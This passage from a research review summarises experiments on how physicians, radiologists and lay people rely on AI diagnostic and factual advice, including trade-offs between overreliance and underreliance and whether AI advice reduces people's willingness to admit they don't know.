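The format also affected the radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 points over a group with no AI (p = 0.001), while the other two formats did not raise it significantly. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was right. Radiologists who saw either of the formats other than the list gave the AI's wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases.

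These differences arose partly because the model failed on four cases in one format and seven in another. Among the cases where its answers were equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

Explanations written by language models were much more harmful to lay people in the mole-or-melanoma task. Xu and colleagues had 623 people judge 12 pictures each, two of which came with wrong advice. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's answer with each kind of explanation.

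| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Highlighted areas of the picture | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that increased overreliance most also improved overall accuracy most, because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 pictures. If people reacted the same way at other error rates, they would be more accurate with a language model's explanation than with the answer alone whenever the AI was right more than 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). The same trade-off appeared with crowdworkers.

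Physicians did not gain in this way. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the language model's explanation, but the difference was not significant.

### When the advice is better than the user's judgement

Lai and Tan's hotel review task was unusual among the early tasks because the AI was far better than the people it advised. With language models, such a gap is becoming normal even when the people are experts.

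*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians with up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources.

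*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians who worked with an AI did better than those with conventional resources, whether the AI or the physician gave the first opinion. But they did not clearly do better than the AI alone. This matches the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues.

The experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows where the lost accuracy went. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts and has a language model answer from what it finds, with citations. The 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answer and its sources, and could then revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA's own accuracy on these questions, calculated from the published counts, was 87.5%. Physicians made 128 mistakes in their final answers:

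- 61 came from not adopting CORA's answer when it was right.
- 44 were on questions that both the physician and CORA had got wrong.
- 17 came from giving up a right answer when CORA was wrong.
- 6 came from giving up a right answer even though CORA agreed with it.

Underreliance therefore caused more than three times as many mistakes as overreliance. The physicians distinguished good advice from bad somewhat better than the people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. When advice contradicted them, they accepted it 64% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.74, compared with 0.43. But the 35% is based on only 48 decisions.

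The physicians relied heavily on whether CORA's citations seemed to support its answer. When the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk because a source can be about the right disease without proving the answer.

This is a correlation, and physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer convincing. Trusting supportive citations was also sensible. When only the physician or only CORA was right at first, CORA was the one that was right in 84% of cases with a supportive citation and 67% of cases without one. The physicians' more serious mistake was rejecting two-thirds of the correct advice that seemed to have no support.

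CORA used the language model Llama-4 Scout in this experiment, partly because a hospital could run it on its own computers. GPT-5 correctly answered about 93% of a larger set of similar questions. A system that accurate would have made only about 52 errors in the experiment, and physicians would have known the right answer beforehand on perhaps 27 of them. So as chatbots improve, wrong advice does less harm on average, but its effects become much harder to study with real errors.

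*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating, both based on the average judgement of three other language models.

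Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). But other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into a good answer more easily than one they would have made themselves. If they make the same mistake as the AI giving the advice, a green light could make overreliance worse, as agreement between two AIs did in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

### Do people still say "I don't know"?

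In most of the experiments so far, participants had to give an answer, but people who use a chatbot can usually admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit this.

All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model each question. In the later ones, they saw answers it had given earlier, and in the last experiment the answer appeared without anyone asking for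 it.

Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | People | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
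| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI were right on 9.2% of the questions, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30. Having money at stake made people consult the AI slightly less often (in the third experiment, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and improved their accuracy. In that experiment, people with AI and money at stake were still wrong 76% of the time, right 16% and declined to answer 8%. They lost an average of 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI.

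Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way to know this, since they received no feedback and chatbots answer most film questions correctly. Someone who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time should expect to gain 4 cents by repeating its answer and nothing by declining. In Fok and Weld's terms, the outcome was bad but the strategy may have been reasonable. The result is therefore better evidence that people trusted an unfamiliar AI from the start, as Jones and colleagues' students did, than that AI has weakened their ability to recognise ignorance.

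The fall in right answers is harder to excuse. About a quarter of the unaided answers were right, so some people must have deferred to the AI even though they knew better or could have worked out the answer, as people did in the meal task.

The AI's effect on how often people decline to answer may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, so a participant who wanted to finish quickly could type nonsense when working without the AI and copy its answer when it was available. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If people do, that would mostly be an improvement, because more of their answers would be correct. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered these questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one.
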